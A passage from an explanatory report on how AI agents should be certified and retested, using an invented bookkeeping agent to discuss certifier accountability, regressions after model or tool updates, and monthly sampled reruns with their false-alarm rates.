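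Mittal suggests that certifiers should publish enough for anyone to repeat the test, put up a deposit that they lose if a repeat exposes inflated results, and have their results compared with customers' experience. Mittal concedes that a dishonest certifier can still profit for a while, and that publishing results won't reveal a biased choice of test files. Publishing is harder for bookkeeping tests, because real bank statements are private and any that a certifier published could end up in a model's training data. A certifier could partly solve this by publishing a program that generates test files and keeping its seed secret until the test is over. Anyone could then recreate the files, though they would be artificial.

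### When to test again

A new model version needs a new test, even if it is better overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) followed six model families on one kind of work, judging whether search results are relevant, and found that new versions lost some of their predecessors' abilities. Retesting only the files that look risky could miss mistakes the update introduced. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that reliably shows which answers an update will make worse.

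An agent's old success rate also goes out of date when its tools or instructions change. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), changes to agents' tools mostly made performance worse, and the most harmful were new tools and reworded descriptions of old ones. Giving the invented bookkeeper a payroll tool could therefore make it worse at bank statements. But in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), revised instruction files made coding agents take the required action 23 percentage points more often.

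A changed mix of tasks doesn't always require a full test. If split payments become more common, the owner can recalculate the agent's overall success rate from its known rates on files with and without them. Only kinds of file that nobody has tried, such as statements from a new bank, need new testing.

The expiry date guards against unannounced changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from running the same procedure on the same dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The paper infers that the provider had silently updated the model, though this is a single case. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that become invalid automatically when an agent's listed skills change. For closed software, however, the certificate covers only the public description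 of each tool, so a hidden change would not invalidate it.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old tasks and on a fresh set with a different mix. The invented firm's used files could not confirm the narrower claim, but they are suitable for the fixed set, which only needs to reveal a change. Each month the owner could randomly pick five old files without split payments, have the agent redo them, and treat two or more failures as a warning. If the agent's success rate dropped from 93% to 50%, this check would give a warning 81% of the time, but it would catch a drop to 85% only 16% of the time. Even an unchanged agent has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year, so a warning should lead to a full test before anyone withdraws the claim.
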